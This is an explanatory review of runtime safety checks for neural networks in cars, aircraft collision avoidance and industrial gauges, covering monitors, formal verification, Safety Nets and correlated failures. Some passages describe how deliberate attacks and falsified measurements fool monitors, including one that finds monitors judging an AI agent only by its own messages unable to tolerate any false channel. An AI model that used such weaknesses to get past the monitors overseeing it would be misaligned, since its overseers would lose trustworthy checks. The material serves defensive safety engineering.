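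Their preferred design adds a second AI system, dedicated solely to safety, that would treat the box as an unknown object and might change lanes early to avoid it. The conventional brake stays as the last resort. Little has to be proved about the second system, because it needs only to make hard braking rare enough to tolerate.

### Letting a learned output into the safety layer

Certification standards normally keep unverified AI outputs out of the safety layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is safe to let them in. The system extends Perception Simplex, an obstacle-detection version of the Simplex design, in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one. An AI system drives the car. A separate layer uses a conventional geometric algorithm to group lidar points into objects, and brakes to a full stop if the AI has missed something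 the car might hit.

Earlier work proved that the geometric algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if it is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This minimum height increases with distance. The researchers can use this result to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

The algorithm can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may also stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane. The AI system already detects lanes, and the safety layer would brake less often if it could use that output. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the lane detection is connected to the AI's obstacle detection, whose errors the safety layer is meant to catch.

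| Connection to the AI's obstacle detection | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither one feeds the other | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: obstacle detection uses it | A network that cleans the lidar data first | No |
| Downstream: it uses obstacle detection | The route planner | Left for future work |

The upstream case is dangerous because one fault can make both layers fail. If a cleaning network misclassifies a pedestrian's points as rain and deletes them, both the AI and the safety layer miss the pedestrian. Using a downstream output would create a loop in which the safety layer and the planner affect each other, and the proof does not cover loops.

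Bansal and colleagues proved that the original guarantee still holds when the outputs are independent. If the AI's obstacle detection fails but its lane detection works, the failure can't cause an unsafe action. The guarantee never covered wrong lane information. They argue that assuming correct lanes is like assuming that the brakes work, because a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic.

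The new link does add risk when both functions fail together. Suppose wrong lanes lead directly to an unsafe action 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and wrong lanes mislead the safety layer 50% of the time. When both functions fail, the formulas in the proof give these probabilities of an unsafe action:

| Design | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 | 92% |
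| Perception Simplex | 0.2 | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) | 56% |

How much this matters depends on how often both outputs fail together. In the proof, "independent" means only that neither output is an input to the other. Their errors can still be correlated. In the tested car, one end-to-end model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or a software fault could cause errors in both.

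The researchers tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the car behaved as if its AI had missed the obstacle. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the AI alone collided in all ten runs, while both safety layers, Perception Simplex and the new design, stopped the car every time. With an obstacle in the next lane, the car never collided. It finished its route in all ten runs with the AI alone, in one with Perception Simplex and in seven with the new design, which usually only released the throttle.

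These runs show fewer needless stops, but they don't test the added risk, because the researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was walking across the road.

Sending information from the safety layer to the AI does not raise this concern. When the safety layer rejects the AI's plan, it can send the AI the location of the missed obstacle and ask for a new plan. The safety layer checks the new plan too and brakes if it fails, so the AI cannot act on an unchecked plan. In another simulator with a different planner, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way instead of stopping behind the obstacle.

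### Monitors that watch the network

Some checkers look for signs that the network may not handle its input reliably, without independent information about the road or the tank. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) classify these monitors by whether they examine the network's inputs, its internal activity or its outputs. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Input monitors detect obvious anomalies but have trouble with subtle ones, internal monitors often need a lot of computing, and output monitors can miss errors because the network tends to be confident even when it is wrong.

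The runway study includes a simple input monitor that calculates four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. Dario and colleagues set limits that exclude the most extreme values in the training pictures, for instance 1% for each property, and the monitor rejects any picture with a property outside its limits. At 1% each, the four limits together would reject between 1% and 4% of ordinary pictures. The monitor would accept a normal-looking picture of the wrong runway.

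Their internal monitor checks the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. During setup, the researchers record these numbers for every correct detection in the training pictures, sort them into groups and define a box around each group by setting a range for every number. In use, the monitor accepts a detection only if its numbers fall inside one of the boxes. Because it checks only detections, it cannot catch cases where the network misses the runway completely.

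They evaluate all their monitors with three measures. Safety gain measures the dangerous pictures that the monitor filters out, residual hazard measures the dangerous ones it lets through, and availability cost measures the good ones it rejects. For a hand-written check, these correspond to caught errors, missed errors and false alarms.

Monitors may detect very few unfamiliar inputs when false alarms have to be rare. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for small devices that tracks eight features of a network's behaviour. It tests the monitor as in Hein's experiment, on a network trained on photographs of objects and then shown house numbers. With a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the monitor flagged 13.6% of the house numbers. A reference detector using the same eight features flagged 4.9%. Some ordinary photographs are hard for the network, and its behaviour on them resembles its behaviour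 on house numbers.

The reference detector flagged 76.2% of pictures with severely altered contrast, but far fewer with most other kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and compression.

A monitor that flags only 13.6% of foreign pictures can still reveal a lasting change. An engineer could count flags over each batch of 100 pictures and call an operator when there are six or more. If the flags were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 batches of ordinary pictures would set off this alarm, while a batch of only house numbers would set it off more than 99% of the time. Successive pictures from one camera are not independent, so the real figures would be worse. The monitor would also still miss a single foreign picture 86% of the time.

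*TRIM*, whose false-alarm rates appeared earlier, monitors a network that finds road users in lidar data. For each of several hundred channels in the network's early and middle layers, it calculates the mean, the spread, the maximum and two percentiles. A second, much smaller network uses these figures from the last four frames, about a second and a half, to estimate whether the detector has just missed a road user ahead. This takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the figures.

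The researchers compared monitors by the chance that a frame with a miss scores higher than a frame without one, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Guessing gives 50%. TRIM reached 70.4%, and a version that used only the current frame reached 68.6%. The detector's own confidence scored 43.6%, worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects that are easy to see and more that the detector misses.

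About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. Even when TRIM is set to catch only half of them, its false-alarm rate is 24%, and only about 27% of its alarms are real. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable. The researchers present TRIM as a signal to combine with other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses a large general model, DINO, to monitor YOLOv8, a specialised network that finds people in photographs. DINO has 86 million parameters and learned from images without labels. A trained add-on turns YOLOv8's internal activity and DINO's description of the photograph into two lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. A small angle means that the two models agree, and the monitor accepts the photograph.

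The researchers trained the monitor on about 58,000 photographs, each labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the photographs in which YOLOv8 had found everybody, and used the same threshold for pictures in unfamiliar styles.

| Pictures | People found, all pictures | People found, accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
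| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Average of six unfamiliar styles | 29.1% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the monitor cuts the share of missed people by more than half, but YOLOv8 still misses about one person in six in the pictures the monitor accepts. On the unfamiliar styles, it misses about two in three. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar pictures, which contradicts its own results.

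Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, applied to the same ordinary photographs, raised the share of people found from 64.3% to at most 65.5%. The photographs on which YOLOv8 failed were difficult rather than unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues point out more generally that a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones, and they recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch.

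When a large model is the watcher, both it and the model it checks have to process every picture, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay this adds. A larger watcher isn't necessarily better, as CLIP, with 427 million parameters, did no better than DINO. The watcher also works from the same photograph as the model it checks, so neither can find a person the camera didn't capture.

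All of these monitors are statistical, even the ones that look like bounds checks. The limits on brightness and the boxes around internal numbers come from examples and are only as good as those examples, whereas a range check on a 10-bar dial follows from how the dial is made. Like a confidence threshold, a monitor that reads a network's internal activity has to be refitted after the network is retrained.

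### Errors that someone chooses

The detection rates above come mostly from unintentional errors. They are a poor guide to deliberate ones, because someone who wants the system to be wrong can choose an error that passes the checks. The Luhn formula caught 99.2% of wrong card readings in the earlier example, where errors fell on digits at random. It catches almost no deliberately false numbers, because the formula is public and anyone can calculate a valid last digit. Similarly, an invoice forger makes sure that the false figures add up.

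Attackers can also alter the network's input. Bloomfield and Rushby mention small images that cause a network to misread a traffic sign when stuck on it. If the network reads 30 as 80, the error passes every check that accepts 80 as a legal limit. Some methods can guarantee that small changes to the picture won't change a network's answer, but they have worked only for relatively simple systems, not for a car's object detector. This favours small networks, though such a guarantee covers only changes up to a fixed size.

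Learned monitors offer little extra protection against deliberate attacks. Ferreira and colleagues expect such attacks to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend monitors built specifically to detect them. *TERMon* did not reliably detect either of two standard attacks when limited to 1% false alarms. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test attacks, but warn that an alteration designed to fool both YOLOv8 and DINO could get past their monitor.

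A check is much harder to defeat when it tests directly for the harm it is meant to prevent. If the rule is that an aircraft must stay inside its airspace, every flight that satisfies the rule stays inside, even if an attacker controls the AI pilot. In contrast, a valid last digit is only a sign that a card number is right, and an attacker can make up a wrong number that has one. But the airspace rule still needs the aircraft's true position, so an attacker may target the navigation signals instead.

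### When the measurements themselves are false

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) proves how many false measurements a Simplex-type guard can tolerate. In the mobile phone network it considers, a learned program shifts load between cells, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback when the loads approach an unsafe level. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, so an attacker who owns handsets can supply false ones.

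Suppose the tank has two pressure sensors, and an attacker may control one of them, but nobody knows which. The sensors read 6 and 9 bar. Either the pressure is 6 bar and the second sensor is wrong, or it is 9 bar and the first is wrong. Both explanations fit the readings, so no program can tell which is true. With a third sensor that the attacker doesn't control, two of the three readings agree, and the monitor can determine the pressure.

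If an attacker can falsify any q measurement channels, a monitor can reliably determine the system's state only if it could still do so after losing any 2q channels. The number is 2q because if two possible states give different readings on only 2q channels, the attacker can falsify half of those channels and the monitor can't tell which half is false. The condition also accounts for what the monitor can infer from readings over time. In a phone network, the channels measure different things, but load moves between neighbouring cells in a known way, so one cell's readings over time can reveal the load in another.

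When this condition holds and the measurements contain no random noise, a monitor can keep the system safe and interrupt the learned program only when the actual state has left the range where the monitor should not intervene. When the condition fails, the monitor must either risk missing a danger or risk interrupting the program unnecessarily. In a simulated attack, a monitor that acted on the harmless explanation of the readings never switched to the fallback, and the load reached 53 times the safe limit. A monitor that switched as soon as any explanation consistent with the readings was dangerous kept the load at 58% of the limit. But an attacker can exploit this caution to force the fallback. In the tank, always using the higher sensor reading is safe, and it lets anyone who controls one sensor stop the pump at will.

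Al-Eryani found two ways to tolerate more false channels. One is to require less information, since the monitor only has to determine whether the system is on the safe side of its limit, not its whole state. In a ring of six cells with eight channels, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if every cell's load mattered, two if only one particular cell's load did, and three if only the total load did. It could still tolerate only one when the loads of three alternating cells mattered, so engineers have to calculate the number for their own safety limit.

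The other way is to add measurements that the attacker can't influence, such as counters inside the base station. With two counters in neighbouring cells, the check could tolerate two false channels, but with two on opposite sides of the ring it could tolerate only one. With three counters, the trusted channels determined the state by themselves, so all six handset channels could be false at once.

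These results are exact only without noise. With random noise, the impossibility half of the theorem still holds, but the safety half holds only with some probability. The calculated number of tolerable false channels also depends heavily on the model of the network, and an error of a fraction of a percent in that model changed the number threefold. The proof assumes that the attacker controls a fixed set of channels and has not altered the physical system. It doesn't cover an attacker who creates real load with real handsets and reports it truthfully, but the monitor then reads true values and the fallback can respond to them.

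Al-Eryani applies the same argument to monitors that judge an AI agent only by the agent's own messages. The attacker can then reach every channel, so the monitors can't tolerate even one false channel. The two gauge rules have the same weakness if someone takes over the network that reads the dial, because they test only its output. One pressure sensor that the attacker can't reach would be enough to determine the pressure, whatever the network reported.

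## A small network backed by a table of its known errors

A monitor of a network's internal activity catches only some errors, because nobody knows in advance which inputs the network will get wrong. Engineers can find every error in advance if the network has a limited number of possible inputs and a table already lists the right answer for each. They run the network on every input and store the right answer wherever the network is wrong. The program then checks these stored answers before it uses the network, so its output matches the table at every entry, however poor the network is. Researchers have built such systems for aircraft collision avoidance.

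### Collision advice stored as a table

ACAS X is a family of systems designed to replace TCAS II, the current airborne collision warning system. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also gives horizontal advice. The horizontal options are clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

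The developers work out the advice before flight. They start from a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move during an encounter, and divide distances, angles, speeds and times into steps. For every combination of steps, a program scores each possible piece of advice. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advice with the best score. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five horizontal tables for ACAS Xu, one for each possible previous advice. Each table covers almost 90 million situations and is 944 MB, so the five need 4.7 GB. The latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory.

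A network can compress such a table because its weights form a short formula that approximates the entries. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, describes 45 small networks that replace a table of over 2 GB and take up less than 3 MB. Engineers train and test these networks on the same entries because they want them to memorise the table, which would normally be a fault.

The networks approximate the tables worst when a turn is needed, which is when accuracy matters most. Boniol's team compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the right advice 92% to 99% of the time when it was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when it was a turn. This is hard to see in an overall accuracy figure, because most situations need no manoeuvre. A bounds check would not catch these errors either, since "strong left" is a permitted output even when the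 right advice is "strong right".

### Building a Safety Net

A network combined with a list of its errors is called a Safety Net. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, build one in these steps:

1. Train a small network on every entry of the table.
2. Run the trained network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, store the entry and its correct advice in a list of exceptions.
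4. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest table entry and look for it in the list. If it is there, issue the stored advice. If not, run the network on the rounded measurements.

Suppose a table gives advice for ten distances to another aircraft, from 1,000 to 10,000 feet. The trained network outputs "strong left" below 3,500 feet, "weak left" from 3,500 to 5,800 feet, and "clear of conflict" beyond that.

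| Distance (thousand feet) | Table | Network | Stored exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | strong left | strong left | |
| 4, 5 | weak left | weak left | |
| 6 | weak left | clear of conflict | weak left |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | clear of conflict | clear of conflict | |

The network gets nine of the ten entries right, so the list has one exception. If the other aircraft is 6,200 feet away, the program rounds this to 6,000, finds it in the list and issues "weak left". At 3,100 feet, it rounds to 3,000, finds no exception and runs the network, which outputs "strong left". If the program skipped the rounding, it would not find 6,200 in the list, and the network would output "clear of conflict".

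Measured the same way as a bounds check, the list has 100% coverage and no false alarms on these ten entries. It also contains the right answer for each error, so the program needs no other fallback. A less accurate network needs a longer list, but the advice stays just as accurate. The engineers' remaining task is to minimize the combined size of the network and the list.

### How much memory it saves

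Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They tried networks with 2 to 7 layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, training each design five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Networks that learned only which advice was best made fewer errors than those that learned all the scores.

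| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Size of each network | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems give the same advice as the table at every entry. On an ordinary processor they take less than 50 millionths of a second on average, well within the one second between ACAS X's advice updates.

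The researchers compare the totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical system. This overstates the savings, because the simplified systems have far smaller tables, with about 2.2 million entries for the horizontal one and 36.5 million for the vertical one. A Safety Net outputs only the best advice, so a plain list of the best advice would do the same job.

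| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all scores, 4 bytes per score | 41 MiB | 1,252 MiB |
| Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of the best advice, 1 byte per entry | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The plain list is smaller because each byte's position identifies its situation, whereas each exception has to record which situation it belongs to. Exceptions take 210 to 280 bytes each in the current format. Christensen's team estimates that a tighter format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, slightly smaller than the plain list.

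Savings might be larger for the real systems, but nobody has shown this. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the full specification covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues put the full horizontal system at about 1.2 billion situations per network and warn against using their sizes for the simplified system as estimates for the full one. A network that still got 99.65% of those situations right would leave about 4 million exceptions.

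Boniol and colleagues compress the full ACAS Xu tables without a neural network. They write each situation as 30 binary digits and build a diagram of yes-or-no questions about those digits. A program then merges branches that continue identically, which are common because neighbouring situations usually have the same advice. Putting the questions in a better order cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

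The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and match every entry, while Boniol's team cites at least 65 MB per table for networks with a Safety Net. On a desktop computer, the diagrams were also faster on average than the networks alone. However, both the diagrams and the simplified Safety Nets contain only the best advice, not the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

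So the network may be unnecessary in the application with the strongest guarantee, because a table complete enough to correct all of a network's errors can also be compressed exactly without one.

### Between the entries

Real distances and angles rarely match a table entry exactly, so Christensen's program rounds them to the nearest entry before running the network. The network therefore receives only inputs that the researchers have checked. The system's advice always matches the table's advice for the nearest entry, but that isn't guaranteed to be the best advice for the actual situation.

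The rounding can be coarse. In the horizontal system, angles are 9 degrees apart, so the program can place an aircraft 5,000 feet away up to about 390 feet to the side of its true position. Distances are 25 feet apart close in and 8,000 feet apart far out, so an aircraft at 51,000 feet is treated as if it were at 48,000. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original table systems instead interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding entries, but Boniol's team describes ACAS Xu as rounding to the nearest entry. If Christensen and colleagues are right, the Safety Net can give different advice from the original system between entries, even though the two agree at every entry.

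The earlier study that Christensen's work builds on, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, by Damour and colleagues (2021), checked whole regions. It fixed both aircraft's speeds and the time until loss of vertical separation, leaving the distance and two angles to vary. It divided this space into 304,000 boxes with edges at the table's grid values. For each box, verification programs tried to prove that all the advice the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. Any box without a proof went into the list of exceptions, even if the network's advice there was correct.

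In the toy example, the two kinds of check can lead to different advice. The box version treats each interval between neighbouring distances as a box and accepts the network's advice if the table gives it at either end. Between 5,000 and 6,000 feet, the table gives weak left at both ends, but the network switches to clear of conflict at 5,800, so this box is an exception. Between 6,000 and 7,000 feet, the table changes from weak left to clear of conflict, so the network's answer is acceptable throughout. At 6,200 feet, the box version therefore issues clear of conflict, while the grid version rounds to 6,000 and issues weak left, and both keep their guarantees.

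A network could be correct at 8,000 and 9,000 feet and still wrongly output "strong right" at 8,500. Checking whole boxes would catch this error, which a check of the table entries alone would miss. The grid version is therefore safe only because it rounds the measurements to table entries before running the network. The box version can use the actual measurements, but proving something about every point in a box takes much more computing than running the network once.

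Christensen and colleagues report that the two best networks in the 2021 study agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. They put the networks at 122 and 218 MB and the exceptions at 162 and 39 kB, whereas in the new vertical system the exceptions take 99.4% of the memory. The older figure for the networks looks doubtful, because the smaller design had 50 units per layer and Boniol's team puts a network with six such layers at 53 kB. More than 2,000 of those would fit in 122 MB, so the unit may be a mistake.

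### Proving properties of a small network

Formal verification can also prove facts about a network when there is no table to compare it with. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy for every input in that region. The verification program then proves that the condition holds, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

One property that Boniol's team checked on the tables is that the advice must be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly behind, 8,500 to 62,000 feet away, flying in almost the same direction and no faster. A proof of this would cover every combination of values in those ranges, including those between table entries, but it would not cover an aircraft approaching from the side.

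For example, an engineer might want to prove that a network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. One unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum.

A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the condition. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first unit outputs 0. The sum is at most 1 in either case, which is below 1.5, so the condition holds for every x.

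Each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases to check. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units, which gives about 10^90 combinations in the worst case. Verification programs avoid most of these by first calculating the range of values each unit can take, then considering both cases only for units that could still be on or off. A larger region of inputs usually leaves more such units, so verification time depends on the property being checked as well as on the network.

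*Reluplex* was the first solver of its type designed for neural networks. Its researchers used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs settled each of the 186 checks of those properties within 116 seconds, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, Vibecheck, finished second overall. Two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

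Verification programs now handle much larger networks, but mostly for small regions around individual inputs:

| Network | Weights | Region of inputs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 settled |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, for example 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 settled |
| Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify | not given | Every pixel changes slightly | 38 of 60 settled |
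| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel changes, by five different limits | 36 of 45 settled, all with counterexamples |
| VGG16, image recognition | 138 million | Between one and all 150,528 pixel values change | 18 of 18 proved |

Programs proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but no program proved any property of the much smaller traffic sign networks.

The competition chose its 60 checks of specially trained classifiers to include hard cases. These networks also show that training for verifiability can lower accuracy. One classified 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

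Verification programs can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such result. On a set of 200 checks of vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200, and the next best program reported 123. The set's creators had removed most cases with counterexamples, so it can't reveal many false proofs. Most methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can matter when a score is very close to a limit. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to produce proofs that a separate checker can confirm.

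Correct proofs of ten properties of a network establish much less than a proof that it agrees with a table. Each property restricts the network's advice in some situations, but the rest of its advice may still be wrong. For the same reason, engineers often prove properties of the checker rather than the network.

### What the method needs

A Safety Net's guarantee depends on a complete specification, few enough inputs to check one by one, and a table with correct answers. Reading a gauge from a photograph meets none of these conditions.

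| Condition | Collision avoidance | Photograph of a gauge |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer for every input | The table | Labels for a few thousand photographs |
| Inputs that can all be run | 2.2 million horizontal, 36.5 million vertical | A number with more than 120,000 digits |
| Answers that are right | As good as the model of the encounter | As good as the person who labelled the pictures |

An engineer could store every dial photograph that the network misread in testing as an exception, but the program would almost never find a match. A new picture of the same dial under nearly the same light differs in thousands of pixels. Rounding to the nearest stored picture doesn't help, because nobody knows how to define "nearest" so that nearby pictures always show the same reading.

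The image proofs in the competition don't fill this gap, because each covers only slight changes to one labelled picture. A photograph taken from another angle, or with a reflection across the needle, usually differs from that picture by far more than the proof covers.

The method can work at a later step, after a network has turned the picture into a few numbers. Suppose a second network sets the pump speed from the pressure and its rate of change. With pressures from 0 to 10 bar and rates from −1 to 1 bar per second, both in steps of 0.1, there are 2,121 combinations, and an engineer could check them all. But a table of 2,121 answers is small enough to use instead of the second network. If the camera network misread the picture, the table would also be given the wrong inputs.

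A complete table can contain questionable advice. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from *Reluplex* on the five ACAS Xu tables, and four properties failed on at least one table. The program produced a specific situation for each failure, and the researchers confirmed these in the original tables. Some of those properties had earlier passed on the few networks that *Reluplex* tested, so those networks met requirements that the tables they approximate did not.

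Boniol's team asks whether the tables or the properties should count as correct. The properties may be too strict for unusual encounters, or the model behind the tables may omit something that pilots care about. A Safety Net doesn't resolve this question because it reproduces the table exactly, including any bad advice, much as the displays on Flight 903 correctly applied a wrong limit.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

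The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, and binding rules are in preparation. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, developers must give measurable bounds on a model's performance on inputs outside its training data. They must also verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft against written requirements. According to the guidance, the statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

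Christensen's team argues that a Safety Net meets these objectives by construction. They reason that the table is the requirement, they have checked the system against every entry, and the error on the grid is zero, so no statistical estimate is needed. This is their interpretation of the guidance, not a ruling by EASA. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* makes a similar argument for ACAS Xu, aimed at an industry standard that the aviation bodies EUROCAE and SAE are drafting.

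EASA's rules are at an earlier stage. Its rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on Issue 2 of the Concept Paper and responds to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the Concept Paper, which adds symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present. Symbolic AI normally includes expert systems, so the rule layer may need its own evidence.

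For a 2026 conference of aviation directors, EASA listed the evidence it expects for any AI system. The list includes defined requirements, robustness tests, performance monitoring, data quality controls, and a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. For a collision table, the domain can be a list of grid values. For a camera that finds the runway, the domain includes fog, glare and worn paint. Nobody can list every image those conditions could produce, so the developer has to rely on testing and on the statistical bounds that the guidance calls too loose.

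## How much reliability can be claimed for the whole

No table gives the correct reading for every photograph of the tank's gauge, so an engineer has to estimate how often the system will accept a wrong one. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours and the checker misses one mistake in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected dangerous mistake in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. This estimate is valid only if the checker is no more likely than usual to fail on inputs the network gets wrong. Experiments with ordinary programs show that such assumptions can be badly wrong.

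### Hard cases are hard for everyone

The best-known evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million inputs, and the researchers compared their outputs with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

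Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

In the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on about 0.4.

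About half of the faults involved more than one program. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by calculating the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 degrees when the other two points are on the same side of that point and 180 degrees when they are on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

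AI coding agents make shared mistakes too. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated an earlier N-version experiment, using the original specification and agents from five vendors. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test.

| Programs | Inputs expected to defeat two or more, if independent | Inputs that did |
|---|---|---|
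| 27 by students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| 13 by AI agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| 18 by AI agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| 17 by AI agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The nearly identical counts in three languages suggest that the agents failed on the same few hundred inputs. An engineer who has one agent write the checker and another write a backup can't assume that the two will fail independently.

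Programs can fail together even when neither affects the other. Suppose steam hides the dial in 10% of pictures. Two networks each misread 10% of the steamy pictures, independently of each other, and none of the clear ones. Each network is then wrong on 1% of all pictures. Both are wrong on 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01% that multiplying their error rates would give. If one network is wrong, the picture must be steamy, so the other has a 10% chance of being wrong instead of 1%.

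In general, the chance that the network and the checks both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Here the covariance is 0.09%. Littlewood and Rushby point out that engineers typically don't know this number for a real system and can't easily estimate it.

### A checker that may contain no faults

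Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating the covariance for one kind of system. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be free of them. They estimate the probability that such a simple system contains any fault at all, rather than how often it fails.

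They call a system perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. Applied to the gauge, let pA be the chance that the network fails on a randomly chosen picture, and pB the probability that the checker is imperfect. For now, assume that every dangerous misreading breaks one of the checker's rules. There are four cases:

| Network on this picture | Checker | Does the system accept a wrong reading? |
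|---|---|---|
| Right | Perfect | No |
| Right | Imperfect | No |
| Wrong | Perfect | No |
| Wrong | Imperfect | Perhaps; assume that it always does |

Only the last case contributes, so

chance of an undetected failure ≤ chance that the network fails and the checker is imperfect = pA × pB.

This multiplication is valid, although multiplying two failure rates was not. Whether a network fails depends on the picture, so if one network fails, the picture is more likely to contain steam, and a second network is more likely to fail too. The picture has no effect on whether the checker is perfect, because its programmers either left a fault in the code or did not.

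Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (2017). One holds a ball for every input the system may meet, black if the network fails on it. The other holds a ball for every checker that the same development process might have produced, black if that checker is imperfect. The two draws are independent.

The table's last row assumes the worst case, that an imperfect checker misses every wrong reading. A checker with a typing error in one limit would really miss only some of them, so the bound is pessimistic. With this assumption, though, nobody has to know how an imperfect checker's failures relate to the network's.

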